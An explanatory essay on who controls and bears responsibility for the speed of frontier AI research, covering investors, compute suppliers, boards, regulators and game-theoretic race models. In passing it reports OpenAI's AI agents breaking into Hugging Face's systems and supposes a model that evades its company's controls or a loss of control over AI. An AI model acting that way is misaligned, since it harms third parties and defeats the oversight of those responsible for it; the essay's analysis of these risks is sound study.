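# Who is responsible for curbing AI research: the choices of shareholders and governments

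## Who decides how fast AI research goes, and what being responsible means

Frontier AI means the most capable artificial intelligence models at a given time and the research that produces their successors. A few companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI, do much of this work. Some of these companies' leaders and researchers have said publicly that the technology could cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction. Other specialists consider that fear groundless. If advanced AI did great harm, which human decisions would have allowed it, and who could have decided otherwise?

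Capability research makes AI models more powerful. Safety research makes them less likely to cause harm, and much of it concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train and run models. Curbing AI research means deliberately limiting capability research in any way, from a delay of weeks to a legal ban. A civilisational-scale risk is a chance of human extinction or of lasting damage to human society as a whole.

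### The chain of decisions

Training AI models takes money. Executives decide how much to raise, and investors can decline to provide it. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi's close reading of the prospectus for the company's public share sale. The sale raised another $81 billion in November. CBS News reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that Anthropic had warned buyers in the prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks". Investors have the most power before they buy. Afterwards, their power depends on the votes attached to their shares, and Anthropic's founders hold just over half of the votes on ordinary matters. Executives can also hold off on raising money. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would not go public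 that year while it continued its safety work.

Most of the money buys compute. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI's capacity, measured by the electricity it draws, roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Cloud providers and chip makers could refuse to supply AI companies. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX leases a data centre to Anthropic, wrote that SpaceX "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity, though Fortune (2026) found no such clause in the formal announcement. SpaceX has little need for one, because the lease runs for 180 days and can then be cancelled at 90 days' notice, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks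 back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. SpaceX also develops its own AI models, so it could just as easily take the computers back for commercial reasons as for safety.

The larger contracts, by contrast, make it expensive to stop. Anthropic owes around $450 billion under cloud agreements that run for seven to ten years, and it cannot cancel most of them. The total includes $111 billion for Google and $110 billion for Amazon, which Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the machines. As thezvi points out, both companies also own non-voting shares in Anthropic, so they profit from its growth as shareholders as well as suppliers.

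Executives then divide the compute between serving customers and doing research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025. Epoch AI also estimates, from press reports, that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and about $2.7 billion on running models for customers that year. Both estimates combine capability and safety research, so outsiders cannot tell from them how much each received.

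Training the models that companies eventually sell takes up a minority of their research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the final training run's share at about 10% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12% for Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax, both Chinese companies. The rest of the spending went to experiments, artificial training data and models that never reached the public. The sample is small, and only OpenAI was at the frontier. But if the pattern is general, a board or regulator that controls only final training runs does not control most spending on capability research. Directors can ask how their company divides its compute, but investors and officials mostly cannot object to the division because companies rarely disclose it.

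Decisions about whether to proceed with AI research are easiest to see when a company trains a new model. Executives usually give the order, and a board can overrule or dismiss them. In 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had lost their confidence. He returned five days later after pressure from Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's employees, and two of the three directors who had fired him resigned, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but they could not uphold their decision against the people who supplied the company's money and labour.

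Employees can also refuse individually. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on the first stage of model training at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". One resignation does not stop a training run, but Coxon's had an effect through publicity. Within days, Altman, Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had all said that AI development needed to slow down, according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

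Once a model exists, a company can use it internally before selling it. This matters more than it used to because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable AI, which then speeds up the next round. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Customers have no say at this stage, and the public may not know that the model exists. Internal safety staff do, but executives may be free to ignore them. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from a group that campaigns on AI risk, the reviewers urged OpenAI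 to assess the risks of internal use before it becomes widespread, and to stop letting its leaders override the company's Safety Advisory Group.

The US government has intervened most visibly in the last decision, the release of a model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline, and Mythos later returned in a limited form with added safeguards, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*. Otherwise the federal government relied on a voluntary arrangement that can give it up to 30 days of early access to new models. An order to withdraw a model comes after the company has spent the money and trained the system. Governments could act much earlier, and Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, suggests limiting the electricity and water that data centres can draw.

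### Forms of curbing, from mild to severe

People who call for a slowdown often mean different things by it. The main forms, in rough order of severity, are these:

- Delay: a company puts off one step, usually for a stated time, and then carries on. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.
- Pacing: companies continue capability research more slowly than their money and computers would allow. Altman wrote that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Dean Ball, who signed an open letter in favour of pacing, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's, as quoted by thezvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*.
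- Capability threshold: nobody may train or deploy a model above a set level of ability until safety and security have improved to match. Amodei has proposed a rule of this kind.
- Pause: developers stop frontier capability research for a period, whatever level their models have reached. Amodei calls this infeasible and undesirable, although Anthropic has said that the world should have the option of a temporary pause, as Scientific American reported.
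- Ban: the law forbids a type of system or research, with no end date. Proposals before the US Congress include a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in virtually every domain.

The order is only rough, because the terms of a rule matter as much as its name. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, has said researchers do not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. A threshold that required such a plan would amount to a ban on superintelligence until somebody produced the plan. Pacing research to a rate faster than today's might feel to most people like no limit.

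It also matters whether one company or country restrains itself or a common rule binds every competitor at once. Some proposals described as slowdowns do not curb research at all. The international agreement that Amodei considers most feasible would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as helping people make biological weapons, so companies could sign it and continue capability research at full speed.

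### Five senses of "responsible"

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, called the incident the "responsibility of OpenAI management". Bessent could have meant that the managers caused it, that preventing it was their job, that they deserve blame, that they should pay, or that they owe the public an explanation. A person can be responsible in one of these senses but not another.

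In a hypothetical case, the head of safety at an AI company warns the board that a planned model may evade the company's controls. One director still votes to train it. The motion passes, and the model later does serious harm.

A director who votes to train a model helps to cause the outcome, and how much depends partly on the other votes. If the motion passed by a single vote, the company would not have trained the model without hers. If it passed by nine to one, the company would have trained the model anyway, and every director in the majority can use that as an excuse. It is hard to hold anyone responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of many hands.

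Like all company directors, the director also had a fiduciary duty before anything went wrong. This is a legal obligation to act with care and loyalty for the company and its owners. A colleague who missed the meeting and didn't vote had the same duty. It is harder to say whether directors owe anything similar to members of the public, who never appointed them.

How much blame a director deserves depends on what she knew and what she did about it. A director who voted yes without reading the warning deserves more blame than one who ordered a second review and voted yes because the reviewers wrongly found no problem, even though both votes had the same effect.

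The party that pays compensation may not be the one to blame. A court might order the company to pay the victims even though every director acted reasonably, and a reckless director might owe nothing personally because the company or its insurer pays. It is also possible that nobody can pay. Lawyers call a person or company judgment-proof when it may cause more harm than it could pay for, and the prospect of a lawsuit then does little to deter it.

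The last sense of responsibility is answerability, the duty of an identifiable person to explain a decision and bear consequences for it. Our director might have to explain her vote to shareholders or a regulator the following week, while the model is still in training and nobody has been hurt. This timing is essential for the gravest risks, because nobody would be left to pay or receive damages after an extinction.

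In late 2025, for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts to rate who is responsible for dealing with 24 kinds of AI risk and who is most vulnerable to them. Over three anonymous rounds, the experts could see one another's reasons and revise their answers. On a scale of 1 to 5, they mostly gave a 4 or 5 for responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Users and the wider public scored 4 or 5 for vulnerability but at most about 3 for responsibility. When harm falls on people other than those who made the decision, economists call it an externality.

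The survey defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, which leaves out blame, compensation and answerability. A high score for developers therefore does not mean that the experts thought developers should pay for any damage. The experts gave comparatively low scores to providers of compute, cloud services and data. This is a little surprising, because a cloud company can cut off a laboratory's computers. Perhaps the experts were thinking of who designs the models, which cloud companies do not do when they only rent out machines.

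### How far informed people disagree about the risk

Estimates of the danger range from negligible to near certain. Hubinger wrote in September 2026 that he personally puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, though he said the risk from current models is low. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind modern AI, called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" but said nobody knows how to estimate the risk, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks extinction is the most likely outcome.

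Yann LeCun, who shared the award with Hinton, is not worried "at all" about extinction. Other sceptics, quoted in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, object to the quality of the argument. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, complains that nobody can test the predictions, and Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University says that policy needs a chain of physical evidence leading to the harm. Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, adds that making a working pathogen is far harder than designing one. In July 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* argued that the danger was remote because AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research, but METR's findings at Anthropic show how quickly that changed.

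Estimates of AI risk measure different outcomes. Saeri and colleagues surveyed experts, who gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 if nobody takes further precautions, and a 12% chance with practical, cost-effective precautions. A catastrophe in their survey could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is terrible but very far from extinction. In an earlier forecasting tournament that the same paper cites, participants put the chance of human extinction from AI at roughly 3% this century.

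LeCun and Amodei disagree about nearly all of this, and LeCun has called Amodei "deluded", but both trace the danger to people's choices. LeCun blames the recent incidents on poor oversight and badly designed containment, and considers them "totally preventable". In an essay quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei writes that the risks of AI "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build ...", and he believes the right choices could make those risks very small.

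## Why competitors speed up when they share the risk

Even a selfish executive has a reason to avoid causing human extinction, since he would die too, but *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (Katja Grace, AI Impacts, 2022) explains why that may not be enough to stop him. Suppose a manager must decide whether to deploy the largest AI model so far, and she thinks there is a 1% chance that it will cause human extinction. Cancelling the project would badly damage her career. She values humanity's future highly, but less than ten times as much as her career. A 1% chance of losing that future therefore matters less to her than a tenth of her career, so she deploys the model.

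Most of the harm from extinction would fall on other people, so a person who weighs only her own loss takes more risk than society would want. Competition further weakens her reasons for caution. If she expects another company to deploy a similar model anyway, she would lose just as much by cancelling hers but protect almost nobody.

### A race in numbers

Suppose three firms have equal chances of winning a prize worth $1 trillion. Any firm can speed up, which raises its own chance of winning by 10 percentage points and lowers each rival's by 5. Speeding up also adds 3 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy all three firms and the prize. A firm's expected value is $1 trillion multiplied by its chance of winning and by the chance that no catastrophe happens.

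If no firm speeds up, each has an expected value of $333 billion. A firm that speeds up alone has a 43.3% chance of winning and a 97% chance of avoiding catastrophe, which raises its expected value to $420 billion. The other two have the same incentive. If all three speed up, each again has a one-in-three chance of winning, but the risk of catastrophe rises to 9% and each firm's expected value falls to $303 billion, less than if none had sped up. A firm that holds back while the other two speed up does even worse, with an expected value of $219 billion.

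| Rivals that speed up | The firm holds back | The firm speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| None | $333 billion | $420 billion |
| One | $275 billion | $360 billion |
| Both | $219 billion | $303 billion |

In every row, a competitor does better by speeding up, whatever the others do, even though all of them would prefer that nobody raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

In these calculations, the firms count a catastrophe only as the loss of their own prize and leave out deaths and losses to the public. If the catastrophe were human extinction, a 9% risk would amount to more than 700 million expected deaths, but every figure in the table would be the same as if it only bankrupted three firms. Speeding up alone would also remain profitable for a firm until it added about 23 points of risk, far more than 3.

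### Racing at a loss

The formal study of AI races began with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that became a journal article in 2016. In its model, several teams race to build the first AI, which they expect to transform the world, and each can go faster by skimping on safety. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice. Disaster is more likely when there are more teams or more enmity between them, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. The danger also grows as the teams learn more about each other. A plausible reason is that a team that knows it is narrowly behind can see how much caution it needs to drop to catch up.

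*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) looks more closely at the number of firms. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but slows the firm down. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts a larger share into speed, and the risk of doom rises.

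Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only up to a critical market size. Above it, they expect AGI to be bad for them on balance, but they race towards it anyway. Dziuda explained in an interview with UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

The same cutoff determines how the risk changes when each firm has more resources, such as computing power. More resources always bring AGI sooner, but in an industry with few firms they can also reduce the risk, because each firm can do more safety work as well as move faster. Restricting compute in such an industry could therefore increase the risk.

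Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper first circulated in December 2025, reached a bleaker conclusion: the size of the catastrophe may not matter to the racers at all. Two players compete, and whoever deploys AGI first becomes the leader. V is the value of AGI, π is the probability that it is aligned, D is what ruin would cost each player, I is the cost of deployment, and S is the share of the value that goes to the follower. The expected payoffs are:

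- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player deploys as soon as leading is worth more than following. The expected loss from ruin, (1 − π)D, is the same for the leader and the follower, so it cancels out. The player therefore deploys once V reaches I / ((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. But deployment breaks even only once V reaches (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π), which grows with D. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where a rational player deploys at an expected loss.

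The region can be wide. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that deployment costs $100 billion, AGI has a 50% chance of being aligned, ruin would cost each player $10 trillion, and the follower gets nothing. A player would then deploy once AGI was worth $200 billion, although deployment would not be worthwhile until AGI was worth $10.2 trillion. Doubling the cost of ruin would raise the second threshold to $20.2 trillion but leave the first unchanged.

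Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a first strike avoids the war, at least for the moment, so it has more reason to refrain when the war would be more destructive. But a company that holds off on deploying AGI still faces the risk if its rival goes ahead.

The cost of ruin cancels out only if somebody deploys whatever the player does. Tan's player chooses between deploying now and watching a rival deploy an equally dangerous system at the same moment. If waiting made it more likely that neither would deploy, or gave both more time for safety research, the cost of ruin would affect the choice again. Tan accepts that cooperation may be possible before a race begins, and cites an earlier model in which a high enough cost of misalignment makes mutual restraint stable. The argument fits the last moments of a race better than the years of investment that lead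 up to them.

Players who think they are safer than their rivals have another reason to hurry, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". It equals D, the cost of ruin, multiplied by the difference between the two players' chances of building an aligned system. If ruin would cost $10 trillion, a player who gives its own system a 60% chance of being aligned and its rival's 50% gains an extra $1 trillion from going first. Such a player goes faster the more it fears catastrophe. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Altman and Musk, who cannot all be right about who is safest.

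Sharing the prize, unlike sharing the risk, slows competitors down. As the follower's share approaches one half, the value at which a player would deploy rises without limit, because the extra reward for going first shrinks to zero.

### When firms slow down by themselves

In January 2026, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Amodei said he would prefer that as well (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). If both men meant it, they are not in a prisoner's dilemma, where a player wants to race even when everyone else has stopped.

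*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a condition for when you should pause if your rival has already paused. If you build superintelligence, you win with probability 1 − p and cause doom with probability p. If you pause too, nothing changes. You should pause if p is greater than W / (W + D), where W is how good winning would be for you and D is how bad doom would be. So p has to exceed 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

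Above that threshold the race becomes a stag hunt, a game in which each player wants to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Both outcomes are stable, so players who prefer the pause mainly need assurance that the other side will keep to it.

The three firms in the worked example were in a prisoner's dilemma because they stood to lose only a prize in a catastrophe. If a chief executive also counts his own death, or other people's, as a loss, he could be in a stag hunt with the same technology and the same rivals. However, one reader replied that superintelligence might save an individual decision-maker from ageing and death, which would make winning far more valuable to him.

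Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask whether firms that care only about profit would ever slow down without government intervention. In their model, two firms can move at any speed from a complete stop to full speed, and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or society's preparedness, advances at a fixed rate slower than full speed. A disaster is possible only while the leading firm is above the threshold, and the risk does not fall as the firm gets further above it. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. Until then, each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's.

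The outcome depends on how the risk compares with the profit from racing. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the risk in a single number, the constant hazard that would make racing exactly as valuable as it is under the changing one. They find three cases when firms base their speeds on the current state of the race:

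- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable, and the firms cannot sustain pacing, which here means advancing in step with safety.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and permanent racing is not.

When the hazard is low relative to the growth of profits, the two firms earn more if both race than if both pace themselves. They have no coordination problem to solve and would not want an agreement to slow down. If AI is lucrative enough, even a risk of extinction that the public would find appalling could count as low in this sense.

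Hassabis and Amodei seemed to describe the middle case. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, two equally advanced firms would each be worth about 16% more if both paced than if both raced. But if a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, and then has to resume, it ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced throughout, and even that small loss is enough to keep the race going.

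Whether firms escape such a race depends on what they can observe and whether they trust each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) assumes that a firm that stops can never restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other has stopped, neither goes past the point where further progress raises the danger by a larger percentage than it raises the firm's profit. If they find out too slowly, they may never stop, in which case disaster is certain.

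Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. Every equilibrium ends in disaster when trust is low, while with moderate trust the firms might either stop at once or keep racing until disaster. Better monitoring can also backfire, because a firm that can quickly detect a rival's stop is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

This need not contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes races more dangerous, because the models concern different information. A team that knows how capable its rival is can work out how much safety to give up, while a firm that knows its rival has stopped can stop too. Secrecy about capability can also do harm. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that keep new models hidden for a while before deploying them. A longer delay lets a cheating firm build a larger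 lead before its rival can respond. In the middle case, pacing may last only if the delay is short enough. This is a practical problem because AI companies already use new models internally before releasing them.

### How much of the speed comes from the contest

In the worked example, firms had two reasons to hurry. A faster firm is more likely to win the prize, and it ignores most of the danger it adds. Gan (2026) tried to separate these reasons in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

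Gan's model covers a "takeoff period" that begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each choose how much of their compute to use for capability research. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers. Compute doubles every six months whatever the companies do.

In Gan's model, a catastrophe is a loss of control over AI or a similarly severe failure. A dangerous AI system creates some risk every month it is in use, and training a more capable one adds more. Safety knowledge reduces both risks. Going slower exposes everyone to each system for longer, but researchers also know more about safety when they reach the next one. With the numbers Gan chose, the extra knowledge lowers the risk by more than the longer exposure raises it.

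When the companies compete, they get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule on research that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6%.

To explain the difference, Gan calculates how much one more month of delay must reduce the industry's cumulative hazard, the sum of its monthly risks, before a company will accept the delay. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.25% is enough to make up for receiving the profits a month later. A racing company counts only a third of the danger it creates, so it would require 0.75% even without a contest. The contest adds 7.5 percentage points, because a month's delay gives rivals a better chance of winning. The total is about 8.3%, 33 times the figure under a common rule.

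The contest can have this effect even if it is not winner-takes-all. In Gan's model, a company that arrives a year ahead of two equally matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one third if all three arrive together.

| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Companies race | 50% | 75% |
| Companies race, but each counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 33% |
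| No reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

Gan's two causes of the danger are the contest between companies and their failure to count all the hazard they add. The share that comes from the contest depends on which cause Gan removes first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule. If companies already count all the hazard they add, removing the contest closes only the remaining 39%, so the average across the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the danger finds every gain from speed three times as attractive.

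Gan repeated the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The contest then accounts for 69% of the gap if Gan removes it first and 20% if Gan removes it second, an average of 44%. The uncounted hazard now accounts for slightly more than the contest. Nobody knows whether 25% or 75% is closer to the truth, so it is unclear which cause matters more.

The contest's importance in the model also comes partly from Gan's assumptions. Gan assumed that racing companies spend half their compute on capability research, then made the contest strong enough to produce that figure. This shows that impatience and uncounted hazard could not explain such a fast race if the other assumptions are right, but it does not measure how strongly real companies respond to the prize.

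The figure of 69 months also needs some care, because a company that spends only 0.06% of its compute on capability research has almost stopped doing it. The company finishes the takeoff period only because its compute grows almost 2,900-fold, which makes 0.06% of the final amount larger than its entire starting supply. A milder rule, which could delay the end of the period by at most 12 months, would still leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

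Even so, the near-stop is what would best serve the companies themselves. Gan's common rule maximises their joint payoff and ignores everybody else's losses.

The race becomes more dangerous as more companies join. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies and 81% with four or five. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reached the same conclusion by dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms, whereas each company in Gan's model brings its own compute.

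If one company cuts its research to the level of the common rule and the other two are free to respond, those two cut theirs only from 50% of compute to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that a rule for everyone would achieve. A model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, described by UChicago Harris, gives a more hopeful result: competitors should slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small cut by slowing down if the prize is large compared with the rest of their value, and by speeding up if the prize is relatively small. The main calibration is exactly on the boundary between these cases, so rivals do neither. It is therefore uncertain whether real companies would slow down or speed up.

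Gan also applied the model to the White House accord of September 2026, in which six AI and chip companies agreed to safety controls and audits but not to a limit on speed. The accord would not slow the race, because each company would gain as much from speed as before, but it could make the race safer if it led companies to do more safety work. If each spent 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%, even if the companies responded by raising capability research to 75% of compute. The same safety effort under a common rule would lower the chance to 4.1%. The model does not measure how well the accord's audits would work.

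Gan's companies would slow down even without a limit on research if every company published all its capability findings immediately. No company could then get ahead. Each company's research would also advance all the others, so each would have to take into account all the danger it added. They would then choose the same pace as under a common rule.

Real publication would fall well short of this. Companies release findings late and keep some research private, and publishing would also help foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. The catastrophe in Gan's model comes from misalignment, so the model also excludes harm from people who might misuse the published methods.

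### How people behave in a race

Evidence about how people behave in such races is scarce. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked each to play a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also earned the player 1.4 units more in that round, whatever the opponent did. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

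The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, or the two players split them if they tied. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The risk of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players often chose Unsafe even though, with the 90% maximum, two players who did so throughout a nine-round game could expect about 7 units each, compared with 59 each if both always chose Safe.

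The researchers recruited 471 people, and their main analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. The results supported neither of their preregistered predictions. People faced with a 90% maximum risk did not choose Unsafe less often than people faced with 60%, and a separate test of willingness to gamble did not predict who would choose it. The group with a 10% maximum, which the researchers added later, did differ from the others, but the paper is inconsistent about whether these players chose Unsafe more or less often.

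In unplanned analyses, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were more than twice as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. This result held up well across different versions of the analysis.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often when both players had just chosen Safe, but the effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113).

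The experiment also omits shared risk, the feature that matters most in the formal models. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so nobody could endanger an opponent or a bystander. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment had no comparison group without competition. The results suggest that people copy a competitor's recklessness, but they do not show how people treat a risk that they share with everyone.

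A follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), had seven AI models play the same game, with up to five players in a race. Adding competitors had no consistent effect. Some models could recite the rules but still lost track of the game or miscalculated their payoffs, so their choices are a poor guide to what company executives would do.

### What the models assume

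All of these models assume that arriving first is worth a great deal. A lead would be worth less if customers could easily switch to a later and better product, or if several companies could prosper at the same time. In Gan's model, halving the prize's share of the companies' value while leaving the contest otherwise unchanged reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%.

The models also assume that delay improves safety. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the safety threshold advances at a constant rate whether the firms race or stop. In Tan's model, the chance that AGI is aligned approaches certainty if researchers have enough time. Gan based the benefit of delay on a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that independent risk assessments and government limits would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan treated this reduction as the effect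 of a 12-month pause. These assumptions are not evidence that a year of delay would make AI safer by any particular amount.

Delay might improve safety much less, because researchers may learn little about the dangers of advanced models until they have such models to study. Gan's equations allow safety research to become more or less productive as models improve, but the main calculations hold its productivity constant. If researchers learned nothing during a delay, going slower would only prolong everyone's exposure to dangerous models, and even Gan's common rule would not slow the companies down.

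The size of the risk is another assumption. Gan also took the 75% from the AI Futures Project, and took the 25% from a forecasting group's estimate of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. Surveys of AI researchers have produced median estimates of 5% to 10%. These figures do not all describe the same event or period, but the level of risk affects the models' results. If the risk is below about 12%, Gan's companies would put more than half their compute into capability research even if arriving first earned them nothing, because they are impatient and do not count all of the hazard. In Fudenberg and Koh's low-risk case, profit-seeking firms would not want to sign an agreement to slow down even if it were perfectly reliable.

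## What shareholders gain and lose from slower research

The firms in these models maximize only profit, but the people who own real companies also want to stay alive. A slowdown could therefore lower shareholder value, the market price of their shares, and still raise shareholder welfare, which covers everything they care about, including their own safety and often other people's.

*Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) argues that directors should pursue shareholders' welfare even when this lowers the company's market value. The economist Milton Friedman had held that a company should generally make as much money as possible within the rules of society, and that its owners could then spend the money on good causes themselves. Hart and Zingales agree about charity, because shareholders can donate as easily as a company can. They disagree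 when the decision that earns the profit also does damage that the owners cannot undo. If Walmart's shareholders worry about mass shootings, for example, ending sales of high-capacity magazines may do more good than spending the profits on gun control. Human extinction is an extreme case of such damage, because shareholders could not use their dividends to reverse it.

In their model, a company can take a clean action or a dirty one, which earns more but harms outsiders. Each shareholder gives that harm a weight, λ, from 0 for complete indifference to 1 for counting a dollar of damage as heavily as a dollar of profit. A shareholder votes for the clean action if:

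λ > (dirty profit − clean profit) / damage

Suppose the dirty action earns $150 and does $60 of damage, while the clean one earns $100 and does none. Owners would vote for the clean action only if λ, the weight they give a dollar of damage relative to a dollar of profit, is above 5/6, which means they would have to be very public-spirited.

Shareholders need much less concern for outsiders to favor a slowdown when the risk is human extinction. Suppose a slowdown would cost an AI company's owners $100 billion and reduce the chance of extinction by half a percentage point, avoiding about 40 million expected deaths. At $10 million per life, a round figure of the kind that regulators use, the benefit is $400 trillion. An owner would vote to slow down if λ exceeded 0.00025, meaning they cared more than one four-thousandth as much about outsiders as about profit. Even at $100,000 per life, λ would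 only have to exceed one-fortieth.

The half point is the weak part of this calculation, because one company's slowdown may barely change the risk if its rivals don't slow down too. Hart and Zingales raise the similar problem that a company that chooses a clean technology may lose its market to a dirty competitor that does even more damage. They leave open whether it is acceptable to do harm that somebody else would otherwise do.

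### What a share price leaves out

If share prices reflected the danger of extinction, even directors who cared only about shareholder value would have a reason to be careful. But prices may not reflect it, for three reasons.

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares. If a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of doing $50 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $500 billion, half of what the company is worth. But the shareholders can lose at most their $1 trillion, so the danger should lower the company's value by only about $10 billion, and the victims bear the rest of the expected damage.

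Investors who fear a crash can move their money somewhere safer or bet on the fall, but neither would help against extinction. Cash, gold and government bonds would be as worthless as AI shares, and nobody would be alive to collect on a bet. An investor who comes to believe in a 10% chance of extinction therefore has no financial reason to swap AI shares for bonds. She might even buy more AI shares, which should do well in the futures where she survives. Fear of extinction could instead raise interest rates, because people who doubt that they will live to retire have less reason to save. But interest rates also rise when people expect fast growth, so it would be hard to tell which had caused a rise.

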